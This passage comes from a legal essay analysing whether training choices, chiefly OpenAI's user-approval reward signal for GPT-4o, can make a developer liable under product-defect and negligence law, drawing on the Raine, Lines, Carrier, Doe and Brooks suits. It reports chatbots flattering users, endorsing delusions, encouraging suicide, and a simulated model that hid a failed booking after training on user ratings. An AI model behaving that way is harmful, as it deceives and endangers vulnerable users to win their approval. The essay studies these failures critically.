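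The proceeding has grown since then. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, October 2026) described four new private suits, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join the proceeding, and separate suits by state attorneys general. By 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, but the Focal still described whether it is a product or a service as a central question in the litigation.

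Schulman can choose between two California approaches, but neither binds him, because Kuhl is another trial judge and Gonzalez Rogers sits in a federal court. The state appeal court for San Francisco, the First Appellate District, will review his rulings. A federal court may reach the question first. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that one federal suit over a killing was continuing, even though a related suit over the same events had been added to the coordinated cases.

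OpenAI's best argument is that each user receives a different conversation, composed on request like advice to a client, whereas everyone who buys a toaster gets the same toaster. The plaintiffs' best reply is that OpenAI trains the model behind those conversations once and then supplies it to millions of people, who cannot inspect or change it. Courts developed strict liability for mass-produced goods partly because the maker is the one who can find and fix a fault that all the units share, and a fault introduced in post-training is likewise built into the model that all these people use. The plaintiffs relied on a similar point in their petition for coordination, where they told the San Francisco court that the original cases involved the same product "(and even version)".

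That point has weakened as new plaintiffs have joined. One recent suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, about two months after the date OpenAI had set for retiring GPT-4o. The coordinated cases therefore probably concern more than one model, and evidence about how one was trained may have little bearing on another.

Congress could settle the product question by statute. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers, covering defective design and failure to warn. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. The bill would let states keep stronger protections. It remains a proposal. If it passed, developers could no longer answer the federal claim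 by arguing that their systems are services, but they could still invoke the First Amendment, because a statute cannot override it.

### Does training make the developer the author?

Section 230, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider." The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A developer that is even partly responsible for a chatbot's words therefore risks losing this protection. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website becomes a developer of content when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not when it merely provides a neutral tool.

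Other people supply much of what goes into a chatbot's answer, including the text the model learned from and the user's prompt. On one view, a language model is therefore a sophisticated way of rearranging other people's information, and its developer resembles a search engine that displays an extract from a web page.

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley examined this argument for defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death. They concluded that the answer depends on the technical details of each system. A system that copies a passage from a source has a good claim to immunity, but a model that invents an accusation has a much weaker one because no other person supplied the accusation. They opposed blanket immunity for AI, but expected plaintiffs to face many other obstacles. They urged courts to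 consider which technical designs their rulings would encourage. For example, a rule that protected only copied text would encourage developers to build systems that quote more and compose less text of their own.

Post-training weakens the search engine comparison, because it moves a model away from continuing web text and towards the answers its developer rewards. If a plaintiff complains that a chatbot flatters its users, and the developer's reward signal favoured flattery, the developer seems to have contributed materially to what makes the words harmful. The plaintiff would still need evidence that the reward favoured flattery, since some sycophancy can precede post-training.

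When a sycophantic chatbot repeats a user's delusion, the developer can also argue under Section 230 that the delusion is the user's own information. That may protect the repetition, but it is less likely to protect an endorsement, since a user who writes that neighbours are spying on them did not write the chatbot's reply that they are right to think so. Character.AI raises a similar problem because users can create characters by writing a name, a description and a definition. A developer has a better Section 230 argument for what a user wrote into a character than for how the model plays it, and Garcia alleged that such characters relied mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

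The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about YouTube's recommendations, without interpreting Section 230. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at oral argument that the statute would not protect material that AI itself generates, but such remarks have no legal force. Federal appeals courts have since divided over whether Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit allowed a suit by the mother of a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge, reasoning that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a suit blaming Facebook's algorithm for radicalising a mass murderer, reasoning that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them.

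The disagreement matters less for chatbots because both courts were dealing with posts that users had written. The reasoning in *M.P.* depends on that fact, and a ChatGPT conversation usually contains no third party's post to arrange. For the same reason, one defeat for the social media plaintiffs may not carry over to chatbots. Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred their claims about algorithms that promoted addictive engagement, because those algorithms worked by selecting third-party content. Such algorithms are the closest social media equivalent of a reward signal based on users' approval.

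In another line of cases, courts look at the duty the defendant allegedly breached. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents claimed that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles per hour before a fatal crash. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Section 230 did not apply, because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, not as the publisher of anyone's message. A plaintiff who challenges a model's training could make the same argument and would not have to prove that the developer wrote each sentence the model produced.

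### Is choosing a reward signal an expressive choice?

The defendants' First Amendment argument begins with the reader's right to receive ideas, which the Constitution protects along with the right to express them. Words convey ideas whether a person or a machine wrote them. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised Conway for doubting that a chatbot's replies are speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech organisation FIRE, called her analysis "cursory". Both criticisms have some force. Conway wrote at length about what makes something expressive, but said little about the readers whose rights she had just allowed the company to assert.

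Precedent also helps the defendants. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes Character Technologies' argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech in the media, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Speech loses protection if it falls within a recognised exception, such as incitement or obscenity, but flattery usually fits neither.

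Training strengthens this argument in one respect. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a social media company engages in expression when it decides which posts to include in a feed. Developers make comparable decisions about how a model should discuss politics, religion or death, and they carry them out through a reward signal. If a developer told its graders to reward gentle answers to grieving people, a court that held the developer liable for excessive gentleness would be penalising it for a view about how to talk to the bereaved. Juries would then decide which opinions a chatbot should have challenged, and developers would have an incentive to make models avoid difficult subjects.

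Conway found the best answer to this in Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*. Barrett contrasted an algorithm that carries out a person's decision to exclude a message with one that gives each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like". She suggested that the second kind might be treated differently, and she raised a similar doubt about decisions a company leaves to a language model. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like these doubtful cases. A concurrence does not bind lower courts, but this is one of the few places where a Supreme Court justice has addressed the issue.

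A reward based on the thumbs-up button fits Barrett's second description closely, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly towards whatever users approved of, rather than to deliver a message it had chosen. A company has difficulty claiming a behaviour as its own expression when it did not intend the behaviour, did not test for it and later called the release a mistake. The goblins are an even plainer case, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to say anything about goblins.

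But a single model can contain both kinds of choice. OpenAI's signal for following its published rules looks like an editor's policy, while its approval signal looks like engineering to satisfy demand. If courts apply Barrett's distinction, the constitutional question may depend on which signal produced the behaviour. Answering it would then require the same internal records as proving causation, and a judge could hardly decide it from a complaint alone.

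Developers' First Amendment and Section 230 defences can also conflict. The more deliberately a company shaped a model's answers, the more they look like its own expression, and the harder it is to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided them. The court decided *Anderson* on this point. Character Technologies reduced the conflict by relying on its users' right to listen instead of claiming to be the speaker. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, questioned what role the First Amendment leaves for a company that does not claim to be the publisher.

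The remedy may also matter. Garcia wanted a court order changing how the chatbots worked, which AEI points out would affect what every other user could read. Damages leave the developer free to choose its own solution, though a large enough award has a similar effect. OpenAI also faces challenges to the speech defence outside California. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a case in which a woman blames ChatGPT for helping the man who killed her husband at Florida State University.

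### When the injury arrives through words

A claim about training doesn't fit neatly into the division between design and expression. Training looks like design because it is a technical process that took place before the user opened the app. But it can affect a ChatGPT user only through what the model writes. The conversations are therefore the evidence of a defect like sycophancy, whereas a court can describe a missing age check without reading any of them.

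In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate a poisonous species. The Ninth Circuit held that strict liability did not cover the ideas in the book. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. It added that software might count as a product when it fails to do what its maker designed it to do. A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart in some ways. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, in which a reward signal lost influence, sounds more like a description of a faulty tool than of a book with bad information.

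The lawsuit over Mathias Habib's death shows how much depends on the way a plaintiff frames the claim. According to the Focal, the suit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor after the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and introduced dark existential ideas to deepen his engagement. If the family objects to the Stoic views of death themselves, OpenAI can answer that many library books contain the same views. The Stoicism is incidental, though, if the complaint is that OpenAI built a system that keeps a distressed teenager talking about whatever holds his attention.

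A plaintiff who blames training should therefore describe the defect as a tendency rather than a statement. An example is "The model drops a correct answer when the user objects, on any subject." A laboratory can measure this behaviour without favouring any viewpoint, as the "Are you sure?" tests did, whereas "The model told him his theory was brilliant" is a complaint about an opinion. Describing the defect as a tendency also resembles the argument that Kuhl accepted in the social media cases, that a feature can do harm regardless of the content it carries.

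It works less well for the behaviour at issue in most of the GPT-4o suits. Agreement is not harmful in itself, and a chatbot does nothing wrong by agreeing with a user who plans to see a doctor. Calling a reply sycophantic requires a judgement about content, because someone has to decide that the user was mistaken or that agreement was against the user's interests. That judgement is easy when a user believes something plainly false, but much harder when a user is angry with a parent or considering leaving a job. Claims about false beliefs and dangerous encouragement are therefore more likely to survive a speech defence than claims about excessive warmth.

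Current law also gives plaintiffs a reason not to challenge training. Their petition in the coordinated cases attacked ChatGPT's memory and constant availability as well as its "heightened sycophancy". The first two are easier to present as features of an app, and a family can win compensation on that basis. But a company that lost such a case could comply by adding a time limit or changing the memory settings, and the same model would still be sycophantic in every other product that used it.

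## Can a training method be a design defect?

A training method can probably be a design defect, at least in California. A design defect is a flaw in a product's intended design that every copy shares, and a developer designs much of a chatbot's behaviour by training it. But the leading complaints over GPT-4o are mostly about features of the app and the rules OpenAI wrote for it. The best-documented training fault is the thumbs-up signal in the April 2025 update, but that update was live for only about five days, too short to explain most of the injuries. A plaintiff who wants to challenge the training would do better to focus on how OpenAI balanced users' approval against its other goals across successive versions of the model.

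SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* lists three grounds for strict liability in California: design defect, manufacturing defect and failure to warn. A fault in training could in principle be either a design defect or a manufacturing defect, provided a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product.

### What would an ordinary user expect?

Under California's consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the plaintiff does not have to explain how the product works or propose a better one. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, use this test in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). They argue that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then give him instructions and encouragement for suicide.

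*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limits the test. Terri Soule's Camaro collided with another car, and a front wheel broke loose and drove the floor into her ankles. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have let the jury decide the case on consumer expectations, because ordinary drivers have no idea how a wheel assembly ought to behave in that sort of crash. It reserved the test for cases where everyday experience shows that a design fell below minimum standards of safety, whatever experts think of its merits. (Soule kept her award, because the court thought the mistake had probably not changed the result.)

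A complicated product can still fail this test. The court's examples included a car that explodes at a stoplight, and few drivers could explain how that happens. A jury therefore doesn't need to understand reward models to decide that a chatbot should not help a teenager plan his death.

The consumer expectations test is harder to apply to ordinary sycophancy. People have no shared minimum standard for how often a chatbot should take the mother's side when someone complains about their girlfriend's mother. The answer involves a trade-off between warmth and candour, which looks more like the wheel assembly than the explosion. A court following *Soule* could let a jury apply consumer expectations to encouragement of suicide, but require expert evidence about excessive agreement.

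The consumer expectation that a plaintiff alleges also has to fit the facts of the case. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, came to believe during weeks of conversation with GPT-4o that he was Jesus Christ, and he attempted suicide in March 2025. His lawyers wrote in *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions during a mental health crisis". The same sentence appears in *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit by the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer who died by suicide that July. The sentence fits Lines's conversations well, but the messages quoted in Carrier's case are about suicide and a failing relationship, so her mother would have a stronger claim if the expectation she alleged were about those subjects.

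### Who has to prove that a safer design existed?

California's other test comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on uneven ground when it began to tip, and falling timber injured him after he jumped clear. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising legs, a seat belt and a roll bar. The California Supreme Court held that a design can be defective even if it meets consumers' expectations, when its dangers outweigh its benefits. A jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would be. It may also judge the design with hindsight.

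*Barker* also placed the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that most of the relevant evidence involves technical matters that the manufacturer knows best.

Many other states place that burden on the plaintiff. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law published by the American Law Institute in 1998, sets out the usual rule in section 2(b). A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The alternative must have been available when the company distributed the product. The plaintiff doesn't have to build a prototype, and a qualified expert's testimony can be enough.

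The difference matters a great deal for AI training. Suppose a plaintiff has shown that GPT-4o's flattery injured them, and the remaining dispute is whether OpenAI could have reduced the flattery without making the model worse in other ways. The surest way to find out is to train the model again. OpenAI has the data, earlier versions and computers to do this, and the plaintiff has none of them. If nobody retrains the model, a plaintiff under section 2(b) has to rely on an expert who reasons from smaller models, and may lose. Under *Barker*, the missing evidence counts against OpenAI.

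The burden shifts only after the plaintiff has proved causation, so how the plaintiff describes the design matters. If the design is "a model that endorses users' delusions", the conversations are evidence that it contributed to the injury, and OpenAI must then justify it. If the design is "a reward signal based on the thumbs-up button", the plaintiff must first show that the signal produced the behaviour, which requires the evidence that *Barker* recognised plaintiffs lack. A California plaintiff therefore has another reason, besides the speech defence, to describe the defect as a tendency of the model and to use the training only to explain that tendency.

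### What do the complaints attack?

The plaintiff in the fourth leading complaint, *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), did not use ChatGPT in the events at issue. Her former boyfriend became convinced that he had cured sleep apnoea. He used GPT-4o to write clinical-looking reports that portrayed her as an abuser, and sent them to her family and colleagues. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969. All four complaints rely on both California tests.

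| Complaint | Main design defects alleged | Safer design proposed |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Conflicting rules for the model; no automatic end to conversations about suicide; features that encourage dependence | End such conversations, much as ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text |
| *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* | The same three | The same |
| *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* | The same three | Automatic termination of harmful conversations |
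| *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* | Removal of rules on false premises and harmful content; instructions to stay engaged; mirroring users' beliefs | Restore the old rules; end dangerous conversations; restrict dangerous users |

None of these lists of defects includes a reward signal or preference-based fine-tuning. Carrier's mother describes sycophancy at length, along with ChatGPT's memory and its human-like manner, and alleges that OpenAI engineered all three to keep users talking. But her design-defect claim covers sycophancy only by implication, under "engagement-maximizing features". Her complaint mentions training mainly as something that could have protected her daughter, since OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests.

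Allan Brooks comes closest to blaming the training. He spent about three weeks in May 2025 believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made an important discovery, and he contacted national security agencies about it. In *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025), he alleges that training models to maximise human feedback creates "a perverse incentive structure", a phrase from Williams and colleagues' experiments on simulated users. He also alleges that OpenAI "deliberately adjusted" its reward model to favour user satisfaction, and he quotes the company's account of the thumbs-up signal. He uses these allegations to explain why ChatGPT was sycophantic, and the sycophancy itself is what he objects to as one of its "manipulative design features".

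Doe's theory connects to training in a different way, through OpenAI's written rules for the model. She alleges that OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required the model to reject false premises, and that OpenAI had dropped this rule by the time it released GPT-4o. Its new rulebook, the Model Spec, required the model to stay engaged instead. OpenAI says one of its reward signals is for following the Model Spec, so a change to the rulebook can change the training. Doe doesn't make that connection, but she could use it to ask for the training records.

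The lawyers' preference for features is understandable. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that courts ask whether a particular feature works like a traditional product component, safety mechanism or control system. An automatic shut-off easily fits that description. A jury can also see that a shut-off was feasible, because ChatGPT already refused to reproduce a copyrighted book. But refusing to reproduce a book is easier than recognising a crisis that develops over months of conversation.

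The remedies sought follow the same pattern. Carrier's mother wants a court to order automatic termination, fixed refusals, warnings and independent audits. She also asks for the deletion of models and training data derived from her daughter's conversations, which would remove that data but not change the reward used in training.

### Weighing the thumbs-up signal

*Barker*'s factors can apply to a reward signal as well as to a loader. The relevant comparison is between ChatGPT with and without the signal, so OpenAI can't justify the signal by pointing to everything else people find useful about ChatGPT.

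The possible harm is as serious as any a product can cause, but its likelihood is much less certain. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. (Lines's complaint miscalculates the first number as 800,000.) ChatGPT would not have harmed all of these people, and many were presumably ill before they used it. The figures show how many people a small change in its behaviour could affect. If a reward signal raised the weekly risk of serious injury by 1 in 10,000 for each of the 560,000, it would injure about 56 people a week. Nobody has published an estimate of the true figure.

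The safer design was feasible because OpenAI had trained earlier versions of GPT-4o without this signal and could go back to one of them. Leaving the signal out would have cost almost nothing, since it had been added to the existing training process.

OpenAI, however, describes the signal as often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Real users find mistakes that paid graders miss. But people also press thumbs-down when they hear something unwelcome, so a model trained without the thumbs-up ratings could still learn to avoid unwelcome answers. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a model learned from such ratings to hide a failed booking.

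For the April version, the balance looks bad for OpenAI. The main benefit OpenAI had measured was that users liked the model, and it gave up that benefit when it rolled the version back within days of launch. However, the rollback did not test the thumbs-up signal alone.

Timing is a bigger problem for plaintiffs. The update was live from 24 to about 29 April 2025. Lines attempted suicide on 28 March, and Adam Raine died on 11 April. Brooks's three weeks seem to have begun after the rollback, and Alice Carrier died more than two months after it. Doe's former boyfriend may have been using ChatGPT while the update was live, but he used it for many months. Even Carrier's mother illustrates the update's effect with a sycophantic reply from 21 April, three days before the release began.

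The April signal therefore cannot be the defect that injured most of these people. It may still be useful evidence, because it shows that OpenAI could change how sycophantic GPT-4o was by changing the rewards. The earlier versions may also have learned from users' approval in some other way. In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it teaches its models by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback", as though this were normal practice, but three days later it called the April signal "additional". OpenAI's training records would show what the earlier versions learned from.

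### How else could OpenAI have trained the model?

A plaintiff who blames training has several alternatives to propose, and they differ in what they would cost.

| Alternative | Likely benefit | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the signal | The model no longer learns directly from users' approval | OpenAI loses information about real mistakes, and other causes of sycophancy remain |
| Give it less weight | Keeps some of that information while other rewards hold sycophancy back | OpenAI must test several weights, and the safe one may change with each update |
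| Penalise sycophancy | Reduces the behaviour whatever caused it | Needs a reliable detector; the model may become cold or contradict users who are right |
| Correct rater bias | Removes the bias before the model learns from it | Data takes longer to collect and costs more |
| Test for sycophancy before release | Warns the company before the public uses the model | Delays releases and sometimes raises false alarms |

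A small change in weight could have a large effect. Suppose the main reward favours correcting a user's mistake by 0.3 points, while the thumbs-up signal favours agreeing by 0.405 points, the gap that corresponds to a 60% preference among users. If *w* is the weight on the thumbs-up signal, training multiplies the odds of agreement by:

e^((0.405*w* − 0.3)/β)

With β at 0.1, a model that agreed half the time before training would agree about 74% of the time with full weight on the signal. Halving the weight would reduce that to 27%, and removing the signal would reduce it to 5%. The numbers are invented, and real training is messier, but they illustrate how a new signal can outweigh an older one, and why the safer design might require changing only one number in the training recipe.

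OpenAI has already used one of these alternatives. It trained GPT-5 with a penalty for sycophancy and reported much lower rates of it. This is good evidence that the method is feasible, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could have used it in spring 2025, because GPT-5 came out in August. However, Sharma and colleagues had documented sycophancy in 2023, and measuring it does not seem to have required a breakthrough. According to Brooks's complaint, an independent analysis applied OpenAI's own classifiers, which are programs that label messages, to one of his long conversations. They flagged 83% of more than 200 ChatGPT messages for over-validation and 86% for unwavering agreement. A developer could use similar labels to penalise those responses in training.

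Correcting rater bias would help less with user ratings, because a company can choose its contractors and tell them to reward honest answers, but it can't instruct the public on how to rate answers. It could give less weight to ratings from emotional conversations, or ask users about an answer again some weeks later. OpenAI promised something similar after the rollback, saying it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and someone with a delusion may stay satisfied for months.

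The lack of a release test is more relevant to whether OpenAI took care than to whether the design was defective, because a test changes nothing in the model and so is not really an alternative design. A test is still relevant to feasibility, since OpenAI already had researchers studying mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made their work part of its launch process.

California also lets plaintiffs use a company's later improvements as evidence in strict liability cases. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the maker of an off-road vehicle changed the metal in a gearbox after an accident, and the state's Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence as proof of a defect, but they may admit it if the company disputes that the change was feasible. In a California court, then, a plaintiff could probably use both the rollback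 and GPT-5's training to argue that GPT-4o was defective.

OpenAI's public statements may help plaintiffs too. When Doe sued, the company told reporters that it had continued to improve ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and de-escalate conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Lines compares two responses from his own account. In March 2025 GPT-4o answered him as though it were God, but when he asked to "speak with the I AM" on 30 October, it replied that it could not impersonate a divine being. His lawyers treat this as proof that OpenAI could have prevented his delusions. The change does suggest that a safer GPT-4o was possible, but OpenAI could have made it with a system prompt or a filter instead of training.

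### How could OpenAI defend the design?

OpenAI can point out that users liked the April version, and under *Barker* their enjoyment is a real benefit. Many people want encouragement, and most of them come to no harm from it. But users' approval is poor evidence in favour of the training signal, because that signal trained the model to win approval. Average approval could also rise even if a few thousand users became seriously ill, as long as millions of others were slightly happier. A jury, however, would weigh the severity of each harm as well as the number of people affected.

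A second defence is that nobody can point to the flaw. GPT-4o's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings, and no line of its code tells it to flatter anyone. Design law has dealt with similar problems, such as a car that rolls over too easily because of how its height, width and suspension work together, although every part is sound. A plaintiff also does not have to find sycophancy inside the model to identify the decision that produced it. Blank and colleagues identified the cause in OLMo 3 by swapping labels in its training data, without needing to know where in the model the behaviour was stored.

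California has also barred one version of this argument. Carrier and Lines both cite section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section took effect in January 2026, so OpenAI may reply that it doesn't apply to injuries from 2025. OpenAI can also still dispute causation in other ways.

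A more serious objection is that an alternative might perform worse in other situations. Under the *Restatement*, a safer design does not count if it introduces other dangers of equal or greater magnitude. A model trained hard not to agree with users might argue with people who are right, or seem so cold that a lonely user stops confiding in anyone. The alternatives in the complaints also carry this risk. A chatbot that ends the conversation as soon as someone mentions suicide could leave that person alone in a crisis.

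OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 are only a partial answer, because they show that sycophancy fell but not what the penalty alone made worse. OpenAI could train two versions of one model, with and without the penalty, and compare their accuracy, safety and effect on users' wellbeing. If it did not, a California jury could hold that against it under *Barker*. Under section 2(b), the plaintiff's expert would have to supply the missing evidence.

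Finally, a chatbot behaves differently in every conversation. Doe's former boyfriend wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", and that after "thousands of hours" of his input it rated him "a level 10 in sanity". OpenAI could say that his persistence changed the model's answers and that he is responsible for the result. Doe could reply that persistent users are foreseeable, and that a model that starts agreeing with them because they persist has the defect she describes. A product can be defective without failing every time. A tyre that bursts once in a thousand journeys has a dangerous design if a better tyre would burst once in a million.

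Because a model's behavior varies, a plaintiff should define the defect by the conditions in which it appears, such as long conversations with a user who keeps insisting. The Raines cite OpenAI's own tests of requests for self-harm instructions. GPT-4o passed 100% of them when each test was a single prompt, but only 73.5% when it had to respond over several turns. The plaintiff will still have to show separately that the tendency affected the conversation that led to the injury.

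### Is a sycophantic model badly manufactured?

OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so a sycophantic GPT-4o was not the product OpenAI meant to build. That suggests another claim, that the model had a manufacturing defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's intended design, and *Barker* defined this broadly, as a difference from the manufacturer's intended result or from other supposedly identical units.

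This claim would be very attractive to a plaintiff. When a product departs from its own specifications, a court does not weigh its risks against its benefits, so it would not matter that users liked the model or that an alternative might perform worse. The plaintiff would compare GPT-4o's behaviour with OpenAI's published rules and would not have to propose a better way to train the model.

The April version could have a manufacturing defect even though every copy was identical. A manufacturing defect typically affects a single unit, such as one cracked bottle, and a flaw in every unit suggests a problem with the design. But if a factory heats a whole batch of tyres to the wrong temperature, every tyre in it has the same manufacturing defect. *Barker*'s definition also uses the word "or", so a difference from the intended result could be enough by itself.

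OpenAI has a better answer, which is that the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy sets a goal, and the training method is the means OpenAI chose to achieve it. A tyre specification, by contrast, gives a temperature and a tolerance, and an inspector can check whether the factory met them. If missing a goal made a product badly manufactured, almost every design defect would be a manufacturing defect, because no company intends its products to hurt people. In litigation over latex gloves in 2002, a California appeal court explained that a manufacturing defect claim is based on a manufacturing process that deviated from a suitable design. By OpenAI's account, its process ran as planned in April 2025. Its engineers chose the new signals, combined them and launched the resulting model.

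The current plaintiffs would also have to change what they allege. None of the four complaints in the table includes a manufacturing claim, and Carrier's mother alleges that GPT-4o "performed exactly as OpenAI intended". The Raines and Doe blame the Model Spec itself, so it would be inconsistent for them to argue that it was a suitable design that OpenAI failed to follow. California does, however, allow plaintiffs to plead inconsistent theories as alternatives.

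A manufacturing defect claim would fit a training run that went wrong by accident. This happened at OpenAI in 2019, when it was using human preferences to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model. A coding error reversed the reward, so the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that the company had told its raters to mark down. The researchers discovered the mistake only after training had finished. If a company released a model like that, every copy would depart in the same way from the design its engineers had chosen.

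## When is a developer negligent in training a model?

A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care in training, testing or releasing a model and someone suffers harm as a result. Negligence applies to training methods more directly than strict liability does, because the jury judges what the developer's staff did, including the decision to release the April 2025 update to GPT-4o without testing it for sycophancy. But in California, careless training is probably not enough by itself, because the state's Supreme Court strongly suggested in August 2026 that a person injured by a product must also prove the product was defective.

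In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, Alice Carrier's mother claims negligent design and negligent failure to warn as well as strict liability. She alleges that OpenAI cut the safety testing of GPT-4o to one week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4, so that it could launch a day before a Google announcement in May 2024, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. A jury could find that careless. But the complaint also says that ChatGPT answered Carrier appropriately throughout 2024 and became harmful only after later updates. Her mother's case therefore depends less on the rushed launch than on what OpenAI did before each of those updates.

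### Duty and foreseeability

California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A court can make an exception for a whole category of conduct after weighing the factors in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). Some factors concern foreseeability, including how closely the conduct is connected to the injury. Others concern policy, such as moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on defendants and the availability of insurance.

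Most of these factors favour a duty to a chatbot's users. Justice Joshua Groban explained in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026) that courts find moral blame where a company knows of a hidden danger and does nothing, profits from a risk it created, or has much more control over the risk than the people exposed to it. All three could apply to a company that trains a model on its users' approval and knows that this encourages flattery.

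The duty to other people is less certain. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In California, a defendant has a duty to warn others about a dangerous person only if it has a special relationship with that person or with the victim. Doe, whose former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write reports attacking her, has an easier argument because, as a bystander, she can object to how OpenAI made the model without proving that the company should have warned her.

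A court asks whether the developer's kind of conduct is likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred, so the developer does not need to foresee the particular conversation that hurts someone. By spring 2025 OpenAI had good reason to expect flattery, since Sharma and colleagues had documented it in 2023. But a company might foresee that its model would overpraise a user's poetry without foreseeing psychosis. The best evidence on whether serious injury was foreseeable is the 2024 simulation by Williams and colleagues, in which training on user ratings produced a model that encouraged drug use and violence.

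The April episode also changed what OpenAI could foresee. On 2 May 2025 it published an account of how the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Alice Carrier died two months later, so her mother can argue that OpenAI had clear notice of the danger. Adam Raine's parents cannot rely on that account, because he died before the update.

### Was a sycophancy test worth its cost?

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while the employee in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a failure to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

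B < P × L

Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero, concurring in *Gilead*, described California's test for negligent design in similar terms. The test weighs the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of the precaution that would avoid it.

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot update and could first test it for sycophancy. The figures below are invented.

| Item | Invented figure |
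|---|---|
| Cost of the test, including a short delay | $2 million |
| Chance that the update is dangerously sycophantic | 5% |
| Loss if the company releases a dangerous update (20 injuries at $5 million each) | $100 million |
| Chance that the test detects a dangerous update | 60% |
| Chance that the test wrongly flags a sound update | 10% |
| Cost of investigating a false alarm | $5 million |

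The test would prevent an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 million, or $3 million, of harm. Its burden is $2 million plus the average cost of false alarms, 0.95 × 0.1 × $5 million, or about $2.5 million in total, so skipping the test would be negligent. If only 4% of updates were dangerous, the test would prevent $2.4 million of harm and cost slightly more than that, so skipping it would be reasonable.

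Now suppose expert testers say the model feels slightly off, a comment they make about 80% of dangerous updates and 20% of sound ones. The chance that this update is dangerous rises from 5% to about 17%. The same test would then prevent about $10.4 million of expected harm, more than four times its cost. A company could therefore be negligent if it released the model without the test after such a comment, even if it had been reasonable not to plan one originally. OpenAI's testers made a similar comment in April 2025, but the company trusted its A/B results instead.

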